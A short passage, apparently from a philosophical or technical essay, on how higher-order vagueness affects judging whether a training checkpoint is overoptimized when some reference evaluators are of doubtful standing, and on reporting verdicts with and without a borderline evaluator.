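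Sorting references into undoubted, doubtful and excluded doesn't remove the vagueness, because the boundaries between these groups can be unclear too. c2 is definitely overoptimized if R3 is excluded, but not if R3 is merely doubtful. When people cannot agree which of the two R3 is, "c2 is definitely overoptimized" is itself a borderline claim. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*, and Williams mentions it as a limit on rules that attach consequences only to what is definitely true. A policy of blocking only definite failures therefore still has borderline cases, and requiring a failure to be "definitely definite" would only move them.

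In practice, a developer can end the regress by listing the reference evaluators before training. This settles which verdict the rule gives, but it doesn't show that a borderline evaluator was competent. The developer can show how the verdict depends on that evaluator by reporting the result with and without it. For c2, the report would state that scores from both undoubted references fell, that the score from a third reference of uncertain standing rose, and that the all-references verdict is "failed" only if the third is excluded.
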